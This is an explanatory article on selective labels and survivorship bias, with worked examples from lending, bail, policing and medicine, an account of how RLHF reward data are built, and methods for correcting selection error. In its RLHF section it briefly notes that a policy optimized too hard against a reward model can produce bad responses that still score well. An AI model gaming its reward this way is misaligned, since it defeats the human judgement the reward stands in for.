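# Selective labels and survivorship in reward data for AI training

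## What it means to see outcomes only for selected cases

Many data sets record an outcome only for cases selected by an earlier decision. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a hospital learns whether a patient has a disease only if a doctor orders the test. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, where a label is the outcome a model learns to predict. Survivorship is a related problem in which people keep records of successes and leave out failures that they saw or could have seen. Both problems occur in AI training data, where raters judge only some responses and developers often train a model to imitate only the attempts that worked.

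Suppose 100 people apply to a lender, and their application forms are identical. The loan officer talks to them and can tell that 60 have steady incomes and 40 do not, but writes none of this down. Of those with steady incomes, 10% would default on a loan, compared with 50% of those without. The officer accepts 54 applicants with steady incomes and 4 without.

| Applicants | Number | Would default | Accepted | Defaults among the accepted |
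|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 60 | 6 | 54 | 5.4 |
| No steady income | 40 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone | 100 | 26 (26%) | 58 | 7.4 (about 13%) |

The fractions are averages over many such groups of applicants. The lender's records give a default rate of about 13%, half the true rate of 26%, even though nobody has falsified them. With 100,000 applicants and the same officer, the lender would still see 13%, only with more confidence. The 42 rejected applicants would have defaulted at a rate of about 44%, but the lender has no data on those outcomes.

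### The size of the error

To state the problem generally, let X be the recorded features of a case, here the application form. D is the selection, 1 if the officer accepts and 0 if not. Y is the outcome, 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. U is the unobservables, the facts that influenced both the selection and the outcome but are missing from the record, here the applicant's income.

The lender wants to know E[Y | X], the average outcome among all applicants with features X. Its files let it estimate E[Y | X, D = 1], the average among those it accepted. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained on such files estimates something different from what its users want to know. The lender wants to know how likely an applicant is to default, but the model estimates how likely an applicant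 is to default given that an officer has already judged them a good risk.

The true average is a weighted average of the accepted and the rejected, so the error has a simple form:

E[Y | X, D = 1] − E[Y | X] = P(D = 0 | X) × (E[Y | X, D = 1] − E[Y | X, D = 0])

In the example this is 0.42 × (12.8% − 44.3%), or about −13 percentage points. The error is zero if the officer rejects nobody with features X, or if accepted and rejected applicants with the same features would default equally often, as they would on average if the officer decided by coin toss. Otherwise it grows with the share of applicants rejected and with the officer's skill at telling good risks from bad. The lender can count the rejections but never sees how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted.

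*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem its current name. Its main example was bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, and the judge may have noticed things in the courtroom that no database records. Over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Medical statisticians had worked on a version of the problem since the 1980s under the name "verification bias", according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms. In that version, only patients whom doctors select for a definitive test get a definitive diagnosis, so estimates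 of a cheaper test's accuracy can be wrong. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that evaluation data come from the same decision system that people hope to improve, so the problem also affects attempts to check a replacement for a human decision-maker.

### Missing at random, propensity and overlap

Selective labels are a kind of missing data, and the standard vocabulary for missing data comes from the statistician Donald Rubin. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), he examined when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused data to go missing, which depends on what drives that process.

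Labels are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of losing its label. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, part of Stef van Buuren's textbook, takes this definition from Rubin. If a lender approved 58 of its 100 applicants by lottery, the labels for the other 42 would be missing completely at random.

Labels are missing at random if, among cases with the same recorded features, the chance of seeing a label does not depend on the label's value. In symbols, P(D = 1 | X, Y) = P(D = 1 | X). Despite the name, selection need not be random, and the chance of seeing a label may vary with the recorded features. Whether the condition holds depends on what is recorded as well as on how decisions are made. If the form had a box for income, the same officer could accept the same 58 applicants and the labels would then be missing at random, because the accepted applicants in each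 income group would default at that group's true rate.

Labels are missing not at random if the chance of seeing a label depends on its value, even among cases with the same recorded features. This happens in the loan example, where the officer accepts about 68% of the 74 applicants who would repay and about 28% of the 26 who would default. The officer doesn't know who will default, but income affects both the decision and the default, so the two are correlated.

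The propensity of a case with features X is its chance of being selected, P(D = 1 | X). If the form doesn't ask for income, every applicant has a propensity of 0.58. If it does, the propensity is 0.9 for applicants with steady incomes and 0.1 for the rest. Overlap, also called positivity, requires every kind of case to have a propensity above zero. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) uses a slightly stricter version, in which the propensity must stay above some fixed positive number.

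Overlap often fails where experts make the decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for pretrial release. If judges never release such defendants, nobody observes how they behave after release, and a model has to extrapolate from other defendants to make predictions about them. This problem remains even when the records are complete. A lender that recorded every applicant's income but rejected all 40 applicants without a steady income would still not know how those 40 would have repaid.

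If labels are missing at random and there is overlap, an analyst can in principle recover the true average from the selected cases. Without both conditions, the data may only narrow it to a range. For example, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives bounds for certain measures of error when a judge sees more than the record holds, and a single value when both conditions hold. Ulichney and Coston note that an analyst can partly test overlap by looking for kinds of cases that nobody selects, but cannot directly test whether selection depended only on recorded features. The evidence against that assumption would be in the missing labels.

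### Survivorship

With selective labels, a rejected case's features stay in the data but its outcome is missing, whereas survivorship removes whole cases because of their outcomes. Suppose the lender accepts all 100 applicants, 26 of them default, and an analyst builds a training set only from the loans still in good standing. The analyst has 74 records and a default rate of zero. Someone could still recover the 26 defaults from the closed files, but the original lender has no record of how its 42 rejected applicants would have behaved, because it never lent to them.

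*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of selective labels. Some labels exist but are hidden, such as whether an untested patient has a disease, and these can sometimes be looked up later with extra effort. Others exist only if the case is accepted. For example, there is no repayment to record unless a lender makes the loan.

The best-known example of survivorship comes from the work of Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. In the popular story, the military wanted to add armor where returning bombers had the most holes, and Wald told them to armor the engines instead, because planes hit in the engines had not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, checked this story against the surviving documents and found little support for its dramatic parts. Wald's memoranda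 are technical and contain no advice on armor. The reasoning is better documented, because W. Allen Wallis, also in the group, later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald had assumed combat hits were spread evenly over the aircraft.

The memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, show how the correction works. Wald knew how many planes flew and how many were lost, but had damage records only for the planes that returned. From the numbers returning with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on, he estimated the chance that a plane survives a single hit, on the assumption that earlier hits do not make later ones more dangerous. In one hypothetical example this chance is 0.85. The engines make up 26.9% of the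 plane's exposed area but have only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. Wald then applied what is in effect Bayes' rule:

chance of surviving an engine hit = (share of observed hits on engines × overall chance of surviving a hit) ÷ share of all hits that strike engines

which is 0.193 × 0.85 ÷ 0.269, or 0.61. An engine hit therefore downs the plane with probability 0.39. The fuselage has twice as many observed hits, 78 against 39, and the corresponding probability is 0.05.

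Wald's calculation required two facts from outside the survivors' damage records: the number of planes lost and the share of hits that each part should receive. Similarly, any collection of successes shows what successful cases look like, but to find out whether a feature makes success more likely, one also needs to know how common the feature was among all the attempts.

### How developers make reward data

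A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to give responses that people want. A formula for a good response is hard to write, so developers train on human judgements, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard sequence, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a developer first teaches the model to follow instructions, then collects preference data, trains a reward model on them, and finally trains the language model against the reward model's scores.

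Preference data record which of two or more responses to the same prompt a rater judged better. Raters usually answer on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have an even number of steps, which leaves no midpoint for ties. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a chosen response and a rejected one. The chosen response may be incorrect, since the rater only judged it better than the alternative. Developers also collect feedback from ordinary users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or side-by-side comparisons. In mathematics and similar fields, they can produce pairs automatically by matching a correct answer with an incorrect one.

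A reward model turns these comparisons into a score for any single response. The usual basis is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y) and that the probability of a rater preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scored response a 73% probability, and a two-point gap gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities. The developer trains the reward model to minimize −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the data set. This loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. It doesn't account for ties, so a developer who uses it must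 drop them or treat them separately.

Next comes policy training. The policy is the language model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The developer draws prompts from a data set, lets the policy respond, scores the responses with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a fixed reference model (usually the policy before this stage), and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy optimized too strongly for its scores can produce bad responses that score well. For InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT largely followed, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to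 train the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning is simpler. The developer has a model produce many responses to each prompt, often 10 to 30. The developer then scores the responses, keeps the best, and trains the model to imitate them. The scores can come from a reward model or from a check, such as whether a math answer is right. DeepSeek used this method to build a set of about 800,000 examples for its R1 reasoning model.

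The choice of selection function can change which prompts remain in the training data. Lambert works through a case with five prompts and four responses each. Keeping the best response to each prompt leaves one example per prompt, but keeping the five best responses overall leaves two for one prompt and none for another, whose best response scored only 0.6. The loss of that prompt is a small-scale failure of overlap.

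A selection rule operates at every stage of this process, and the table sets out what each one leaves out.

| Stage | Selection rule | What is missing | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling responses to compare | The choice of prompts and the model's own probabilities | Judgements of responses that no rater saw | Selective labels |
| Choosing raters | Recruitment and screening tests | Judgements of people outside the pool | Selective labels, or survivorship if the developer deletes a rater's answers because of what they were |
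| Building chosen-rejected pairs | Rules on ties and unclear answers | Comparisons that raters made and the developer dropped | Survivorship |
| Collecting user feedback | Each user's decision to click | The opinions of users who did not click | Selective labels |
| Policy training | The policy's current probabilities | Human judgements of the new responses, which the reward model's scores replace | Selective labels |
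| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | A reward score or a pass-fail check | Attempts that scored badly or failed | Survivorship |

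## How selection distorts predictions in lending and bail

A model trained on the loans a lender granted usually underestimates the risk that applicants will default, because loan officers tried to turn away those who would. Similarly, judges try to release defendants who will return to court, so a model trained on released defendants underestimates the risk that defendants in general will fail to return. Police search data cause the opposite error. Officers search people they suspect, so a model trained on the results overestimates how many pedestrians carry contraband.

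New York City's bail courts make it possible to estimate the size of the error. They assign judges to cases by a rotating schedule, which is close to random, and some judges release far more defendants than others. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used 595,186 cases that 268 judges heard between 2008 and 2013. The outcome was pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. Because the judges see similar mixes of defendants, a judge who released everyone would reveal the true misconduct rate. No such judge exists, so the economists looked at how misconduct among released defendants varied with a judge's release rate, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. (The contraction method of Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues also exploits differences in leniency.)

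The table shows these estimates beside figures from *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), a later paper that uses a slightly smaller sample from the same courts.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released before trial | 76.0% | 68.9% |
| Misconduct among the released | 27.1% | 33.6% |
| Average prediction, for all defendants, of a model trained on the released | 31.1% | 34.1% |
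| Estimated misconduct if judges released everyone | 34.6% | 43.6% |

The model in the third row is a linear regression on 12 recorded features, such as age, prior convictions and type of charge, but not race. It corrects a little for selection, because detained defendants had worse records and so have higher predicted misconduct rates. Across both groups, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 30.3%. The model's average prediction for all defendants was 32.7%, while the extrapolated rates imply a true figure of about 39%. Most of the gap remains, which suggests that judges acted on information missing from the 12 features. The 39% estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the release rates of the most lenient judges, some of whom released 85% of defendants or more.

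### Cases that experts always reject

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the usual corrections for unrepresentative samples often cannot fix errors like these, even when the data record everything relevant that the experts saw. Those corrections typically give more weight to labelled cases of a kind that is rare in the sample, so they need at least a few of each kind. But the experts are trying to predict the same outcome as the model, so the kinds of case they find easiest to reject never receive labels.

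One study examined this problem using 83,311 referrals, about 47,305 children, made to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County between 2010 and 2014. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the data show whether a child was placed outside the home within the next 730 days only for those referrals. A model trained on the investigated cases gave fairly low risk scores to cases that call workers would almost certainly dismiss. This is reassuring, but there were few such cases, and nobody knows their true outcomes.

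De-Arteaga and colleagues built a second version of the data in which the correct outcome of every referral was known. They kept the real decisions and outcomes wherever the estimated chance of an investigation was above 90%, and treated all other referrals as correctly dismissed. A model trained on the investigated cases gave many of the dismissed cases risk scores that were too high. The researchers could detect this error only by adding the dismissed cases to the investigated ones in the test data.

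They propose using the experts' decision as the label wherever the chance of selection is very low (below 5% in their experiments). This assumes that experts who consistently agree are right. If the experts share a prejudice, the method copies it into the labels. It also doesn't correct for factors missing from the data.

### A stricter standard for one group

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that selective labels can cause a model trained on the decisions of prejudiced officials to reverse their prejudice, although many people expect such a model to reproduce it.

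Suppose two groups of loan applicants have identical application forms. A loan officer learns each applicant's true chance of default by talking to them, and in both groups these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 50%. The officer accepts members of group A if their chance of default is below 40%, but members of group B only if it is below 20%. The table shows what a model would learn from training data built in four different ways.

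| Training data | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B | Group the model favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 20% default | 10% default | B |
| All applicants, labelled with the officer's decision | 80% accepted | 40% accepted | A |
| All applicants, with rejected ones coded as not repaying | 64% repay | 36% repay | A |
| All applicants, with rejected ones coded as not defaulting | 16% default | 4% default | B |

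The true default rate is 25% in both groups. In the first row, the model underestimates this rate for everyone, but by more for group B, because only B's safest members got loans. A lender using this model with a 15% cutoff would accept every B applicant and reject every A applicant. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

The general argument is short. Let Y be 1 if a loan is repaid and G be 1 for members of the group the officer disfavors. The officer accepts an applicant when the expected outcome, given everything the officer knows, is high enough:

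E[Y | X, U, G] ≥ c + τG

Here c is the ordinary standard and τ is the extra amount that the officer demands from the disfavored group. Now split the expected outcome into m(X, G), the average for applicants with the same form and group, and V, the amount by which the officer's private information raises or lowers it. The officer accepts when V ≥ c + τG − m(X, G), so the average outcome among accepted applicants is

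E[Y | X, G, D = 1] = m(X, G) + E[V | X, G, V ≥ c + τG − m(X, G)]

A larger τ raises the cutoff that V must pass in the disfavored group. The average of the values above a cutoff cannot fall when the cutoff rises, so predicted repayment for that group rises or stays the same, while predictions for everyone else do not change. This result depends on the officer knowing something that is not on the form. Otherwise, V would always be zero and the extra strictness would not change the predictions.

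The argument also applies to searches, where prejudice creates more labels instead of fewer. Police who are biased against Black pedestrians search them on weaker suspicion, so more of the people they search carry nothing, and the predicted risk for Black pedestrians falls. If officers searched every Black pedestrian, the selection error for that group would disappear. Similarly, an official who applies a looser standard to a group makes its accepted members look worse.

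The theorem describes how predictions change as prejudice grows, and does not imply that the disfavored group will have lower predicted risk than the other group. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, illustrate it with hypothetical judges who hold Black defendants to a higher standard, so that released Black defendants are safer than released white defendants. In New York, however, released Black defendants had a higher misconduct rate than released white defendants (33.6% against 27.1%). The New York figures do fit the weaker claim that selection lowers the observed rate more for Black defendants, since the rate among those released was below the estimated true rate by 10 percentage points for Black defendants and 7.5 for white defendants. But a higher underlying misconduct rate among Black defendants could produce that difference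 even if judges applied the same standard to everyone.

Reversal can still occur when the officials' judgements contain some random error, provided that the error is unrelated to the outcome and the unobservables and has a suitable distribution, such as a bell curve. It is less certain when the model cannot use group membership. Suppose the only recorded feature is a neighborhood, and nearly all its residents are white. If prejudiced police start searching more of the few Black pedestrians there, the new labels lower the predicted risk for the whole neighborhood, and most of the people who benefit are white. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate, which would not be true if officers planted evidence. They further assume that prejudice takes the form of a different threshold, but stereotypes or less accurate judgements about one group could have other effects.

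### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth tested the argument on records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk program, under which police stopped pedestrians more than 4 million times between 2008 and 2013 and searched more than 350,000. They kept only stops of Black and non-Hispanic white pedestrians that led to a search, so that they knew whether each person carried contraband. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object, as the unobservable.

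They used half the data to predict contraband from the recorded features, race and the officer's reason. In the other half, they simulated police who searched only people whose predicted risk passed a threshold, and varied how much lower the threshold was for Black pedestrians. The simulated police always searched half the people, but between 80% and 95% of those searched were Black. The researchers then trained new models without the officer's reason and counted how many Black pedestrians each model placed in the riskier half.

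As the simulated prejudice grew, the model trained on the outcomes of searches placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. Models trained to predict the search itself, or trained with unsearched people coded as carrying nothing, placed more of them there. This shows that the effect can occur even with finite data and an imperfect model. The simulated officers followed the threshold rule that the theory assumes, so the result doesn't show that real officers behave this way.

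### Filling in the missing outcomes

Both alternatives in the simulation are common in practice. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring software often train it to predict past hiring decisions. Such a model learns the official's standard directly, including any extra strictness toward one group.

Coding missing outcomes as zero is common in medicine. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) point out in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that many models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, treat untested patients as healthy. Developers do this because a model trained only on tested patients might apply to only a small fraction of patients. But if doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, more of that group's sick patients are labeled healthy. A model can then underestimate the group's risk, and doctors who rely on it may test the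 group even less.

Unequal testing does not always make a model less accurate for one group than another. Chang and colleagues show that no such gap arises if the groups have the same distribution of features and the same relationship between features and disease, because the model then cannot distinguish them. They consider these conditions unlikely in most healthcare settings.

The effect of coding missing outcomes as zero depends on what zero means. In medicine, zero means no disease, which matches the doctor's guess, because doctors tend not to test patients they think are healthy. In the third row of the loan table, zero means the applicant did not repay, which matches the officer's guess about rejected applicants. The label then reflects the selector's opinion, so a group held to a stricter standard looks worse. In the fourth row, zero means no default, the opposite of what the officer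 expected, so the applicants who worried the officer most look safe.

Judges' decisions also distort the outcomes in bail records. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania courts. Only 0.01% of defendants denied bail failed to appear, because they were held in custody; the few exceptions typically involved events such as escape or death. A model trained on these records without correction learns to predict that the defendants judges considered most dangerous will reliably come to court.

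Steging and Zbiegień compared five treatments of these cases:

- keeping the recorded outcomes
- counting every detained defendant as a failure to appear
- dropping detained defendants
- dropping them and reweighting the rest
- copying outcomes from similar released defendants

They tried each treatment with three types of model, and the treatment changed the predictions more than the type of model did. Reweighting made almost no difference compared with dropping the cases. Accuracy on released defendants was little help in choosing a treatment, because all the combinations scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

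### Effects on measured fairness and accuracy

Selection can also mislead a lender that tries to treat groups equally. One common standard, equal opportunity, requires a lender to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. In the example of groups A and B, suppose the form now records everything the officer knew, so a model can predict each applicant's risk correctly. The lender wants to approve half the creditworthy applicants in each group. Using the loans it has already granted, it sets the maximum default risk at about 17.5% for A and 9.5% for B. Among all applicants, these cutoffs approve 43% of the creditworthy ones in A and only 24% in B.

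*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) reports this effect in a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants. Adjusting for fairness on past loans always produced a stricter cutoff for the disadvantaged group than adjusting on all applicants would have. In both this study and Rambachan and Roth's, harsh screening makes a group's accepted members look good. That helps the group if the lender uses one cutoff for everyone, but hurts it if the lender sets a separate cutoff for each group based on its accepted members.

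Arnold and colleagues measured how an algorithm's release recommendations in New York City would differ between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They trained a model on released defendants, without using race, and had it recommend release for 73% of all defendants, the city's actual release rate. It recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with equal potential for misconduct, the gap was still 7.9 points, so differences in that potential explained only about a quarter of the original gap. Most of the disparity was among defendants who would commit misconduct if released. The published estimates imply that the algorithm would recommend release for about 65% of white defendants in this group and 49% of Black defendants.

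Selective labels had little effect on this measurement in these courts. When Arnold and colleagues calculated the disparity using only released defendants, it was 1.2 points lower, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Their later paper, on risk scores instead of release recommendations, reaches a similar conclusion. A conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Correcting for selection reduced the model's mean squared error by about 12.5% but left the disparity almost unchanged, at 2.7 points. The disparity came mainly from the inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

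Selection had a clearer effect on measured disparities in consumer lending. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, studied 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Both the bank and the applicant acted as selectors, because a loan was funded only if the bank approved it and the applicant accepted its terms. Applicants from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of all applications but 19.7% of those funded.

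Nobody knows how the unfunded loans would have turned out, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. They used a fifth of the data to estimate how the chances of funding and default depend on an applicant's features, and drew artificial funding decisions and defaults from those estimates. In training, they gave every model the outcomes of only the funded applications, though some models used estimated outcomes for the rest. They tested the models on all applicants and on funded applicants alone.

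Tests on funded applicants understated the difference in average predicted risk between advantaged and disadvantaged regions for every method. They also overstated how well some models ranked applicants by risk, including the models trained only on funded loans. A bank that evaluated these models in the usual way, on funded applicants, would have thought them fairer and more accurate than they were. The simulated funding decisions depended only on recorded features, so the distortion came entirely from the different mix of applicants. Real decisions may also depend on factors that weren't recorded, which this design leaves out. When a bank uses such a model to choose its next borrowers, the model also determines which labels the bank sees later. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes this loop.

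### Predicting the direction of the error

For a model trained only on selected cases, the error in its average prediction has an equivalent form that makes its direction easier to see:

E[Y | X, D = 1] − E[Y | X] = Cov(D, Y | X) ÷ P(D = 1 | X)

The covariance is positive if, among cases with the same recorded features, the selector tended to choose those where Y is 1, and negative if the selector tended to avoid them. Loan officers avoid defaulters, so the model underestimates default. Police officers and hotline workers look for contraband and abuse, so a model trained on their cases overestimates how likely each is. If selectors knew nothing relevant beyond the record, the covariance is zero, although the model may still have to extrapolate to kinds of cases that nobody selected.

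The direction of the error therefore depends on what the selector knew and whom the selector favored, and good intentions do not determine it. Suppose a loan officer favors charming applicants, believing them to be reliable, when they default more often than others with the same information on their application forms. The covariance between approval and default is then positive, and a model trained on that officer's loans will overestimate the risk of default.

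## Corrections developed for lending and bail

To correct a selection error, an analyst must estimate its size as well as its direction, which requires either an assumption about the rejected cases or new information about them. In the earlier loan example, all 100 applicants have identical application forms, and the officer accepts 58 of them. On average, 7.4 of those 58 default, while the true default rate for all 100 is 26%.

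### Weighting the accepted cases

Inverse propensity weighting lets each accepted case stand in for similar cases that the selector rejected. If applicants of a certain kind have a one in four chance of getting a loan, each one who gets it counts as four. For n cases, accepted and rejected, the estimated average outcome is

(1/n) × Σ DᵢYᵢ ÷ π(Xᵢ)

where π(X) is the propensity, P(D = 1 | X). Rejected cases add zero to the sum, so the formula does not need their outcomes. Among cases with features X, the weighted outcomes average π(X) × E[Y | X, D = 1] ÷ π(X), or simply E[Y | X, D = 1]. If labels are missing at random, this equals E[Y | X], the average the lender wants.

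In the loan example, weighting leaves the estimated default rate unchanged at about 13%. The applicants' forms are identical, so every applicant has a propensity of 0.58 and every accepted applicant counts as 1.72 people. The 58 loans become 100, and the 7.4 defaults become 12.8.

If the form asked about income, weighting would work. The 5.4 defaults among accepted applicants with steady incomes would count as 5.4 ÷ 0.9 = 6, and the 2 defaults among the others as 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20, for a total of 26. But the estimate would depend heavily on the four accepted applicants without steady incomes. Each counts as ten people, so each default among them adds 10 percentage points. There is a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four defaults, which would make the estimate about 6%. Analysts often cap large weights to limit such swings, but this brings back some of the original error. Weighting cannot help if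 the officer accepts nobody of a certain kind, which is why De-Arteaga and colleagues expect this type of correction to fail when experts agree on whom to reject.

Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with a prediction model. The analyst estimates the propensity, π̂(X), and also trains a model on the accepted cases to predict the outcome, μ̂(X). The estimate is the average over all cases of

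μ̂(Xᵢ) + (Dᵢ ÷ π̂(Xᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ))

The first term is a prediction for every case. The second uses the model's mistakes on accepted cases, suitably weighted, to correct those predictions. If μ(X) is the true average outcome among accepted cases with features X, the remaining error for such cases is

(μ̂(X) − μ(X)) × (π̂(X) − π(X)) ÷ π̂(X)

The combined estimate has no bias if either the prediction or the propensity is right. When both are slightly wrong, the bias is usually small because their errors multiply. Suppose the form records income, and half of the applicants without a steady income would default. The lender's model predicts 30% for this group, and the lender estimates their propensity as 0.125 when it is really 0.1. The prediction alone is 20 points too low. Weighting alone gives 40%, which is 10 points too low, and the combined estimate is 46%, which is 4 points too low.

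The double protection covers only mistakes in estimating these two quantities. The method still requires overlap and labels that are missing at random, so with identical forms it again gives 13%.

### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman proposed a correction that allows for unobservables. It describes the selection and the outcome with two equations:

D = 1 if Xa + u > 0, and otherwise D = 0

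Y = Xb + v

Here a and b are coefficients to estimate, u stands for the unobservables that affect selection, and v for those that affect the outcome. The model assumes that u and v follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) and that u has a variance of 1. If ρ is the covariance between them, the average outcome among accepted cases is

E[Y | X, D = 1] = Xb + ρ × λ(Xa), where λ(z) = φ(z) ÷ Φ(z)

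φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. The analyst first uses all the cases, accepted and rejected, to estimate a. The next step is to calculate λ for each accepted case and regress the outcome on X and λ together. The coefficient on λ is an estimate of ρ, and dropping the λ term gives predictions for everyone.

The correction is largest for people who were unlikely to be accepted, because an applicant who gets a loan despite a weak application form probably impressed the officer in some other way. λ is about 0.2 at a propensity of 0.9 and about 1.75 at 0.1.

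The method's weakness is that it depends on the assumed curve. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) describes the model as only weakly identified without further constraints, which means that the data can separate the effect of selection from the effects of X only through the shape of λ. Over much of its range λ is close to a straight line, so the two are hard to tell apart. In the loan example, λ is the same for all 58 accepted applicants, so the regression cannot separate its effect from the constant. Researchers therefore look for a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, such as how busy the loan officer was that day. Yes-or-no outcomes such as default cause more trouble, and versions of the model for them can fail to recover the right coefficients.

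### Reject inference

Credit analysts use a family of methods called reject inference to assign outcomes to rejected applicants. In a typical procedure, they train a model on accepted applicants, use it to predict how the rejected ones would have behaved, and retrain it on everyone, treating the predictions as observed outcomes.

If the analyst uses the predictions unchanged, the procedure adds no information. The model predicts that 12.8% of the 42 rejected applicants would default, and retraining gives the same figure. Analysts who suspect that rejected applicants are riskier than the model predicts can multiply the predictions by some factor. In the loan example, a factor of 2 gives an overall default rate of 18.1%, and a factor of 3 gives 23.5%. The right factor is about 3.5, but the lender cannot determine this from its files.

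*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) applies a more elaborate version to medicine. It uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating each untested patient's probability of disease and refitting the model with those estimates. On synthetic data, this reduced the performance gap between groups without making the model worse at ranking patients by risk, and results on a sepsis task were similar. Such a procedure's assumptions about testing still limit how well it can recover the missing labels.

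### Bounds

An analyst can report the full range of default rates that the data allow instead of choosing one value for the missing outcomes. The overall default rate is 7.4% if all 42 rejected applicants would have repaid and 49.4% if all of them would have defaulted. This range is certain to contain the true rate, but it is 42 percentage points wide because the officer rejected 42% of applicants, and it would be just as wide with 100,000 applicants at the same rejection rate.

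Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed a way to report ranges between this worst case and a single number. They write the true average as

E[Y | X] = E[Y | X, D = 1] + P(D = 0 | X) × δ(X)

where δ(X) is how much more often rejected applicants would default than accepted ones with the same features. Setting δ to zero amounts to assuming that labels are missing at random, and letting it take any possible value gives the worst-case range. In between, the analyst chooses limits. One option is to assume that rejected applicants are at least as likely to default as accepted ones, but no more than Γ times as likely.

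In the loan example, Γ = 2 gives a range of 12.8% to 18.1%, which excludes the true 26%. Raising Γ to 4 widens the range to 12.8% to 28.8%, which includes it. Because the range depends so heavily on the assumed Γ, it helps to ask how large Γ would have to be to overturn a conclusion, and whether a value that large is plausible.

The researchers did this with 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia from July 2017 to July 2019. The bank had funded about a third of them. A conventional score, trained on funded loans, had a mean squared error of 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for those with above-median incomes. The ranges for the two groups overlapped only when Γ reached 1.69. Selection could therefore explain the disparity only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones.

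Conclusions about how well the score ranks applicants were less secure. A standard measure is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer, where 50% is no better than guessing. If labels are missing at random, this chance is about 64% for the conventional score. At Γ = 1.5, it could be anywhere from 57.5% to 70.5%.

Rambachan and colleagues also trained cautious scores that predict the highest default risk consistent with a given Γ. If the bank funded only the safest third of applicants, switching from the conventional score to the cautious one with Γ = 2 would change the decision on 10.1% of applications.

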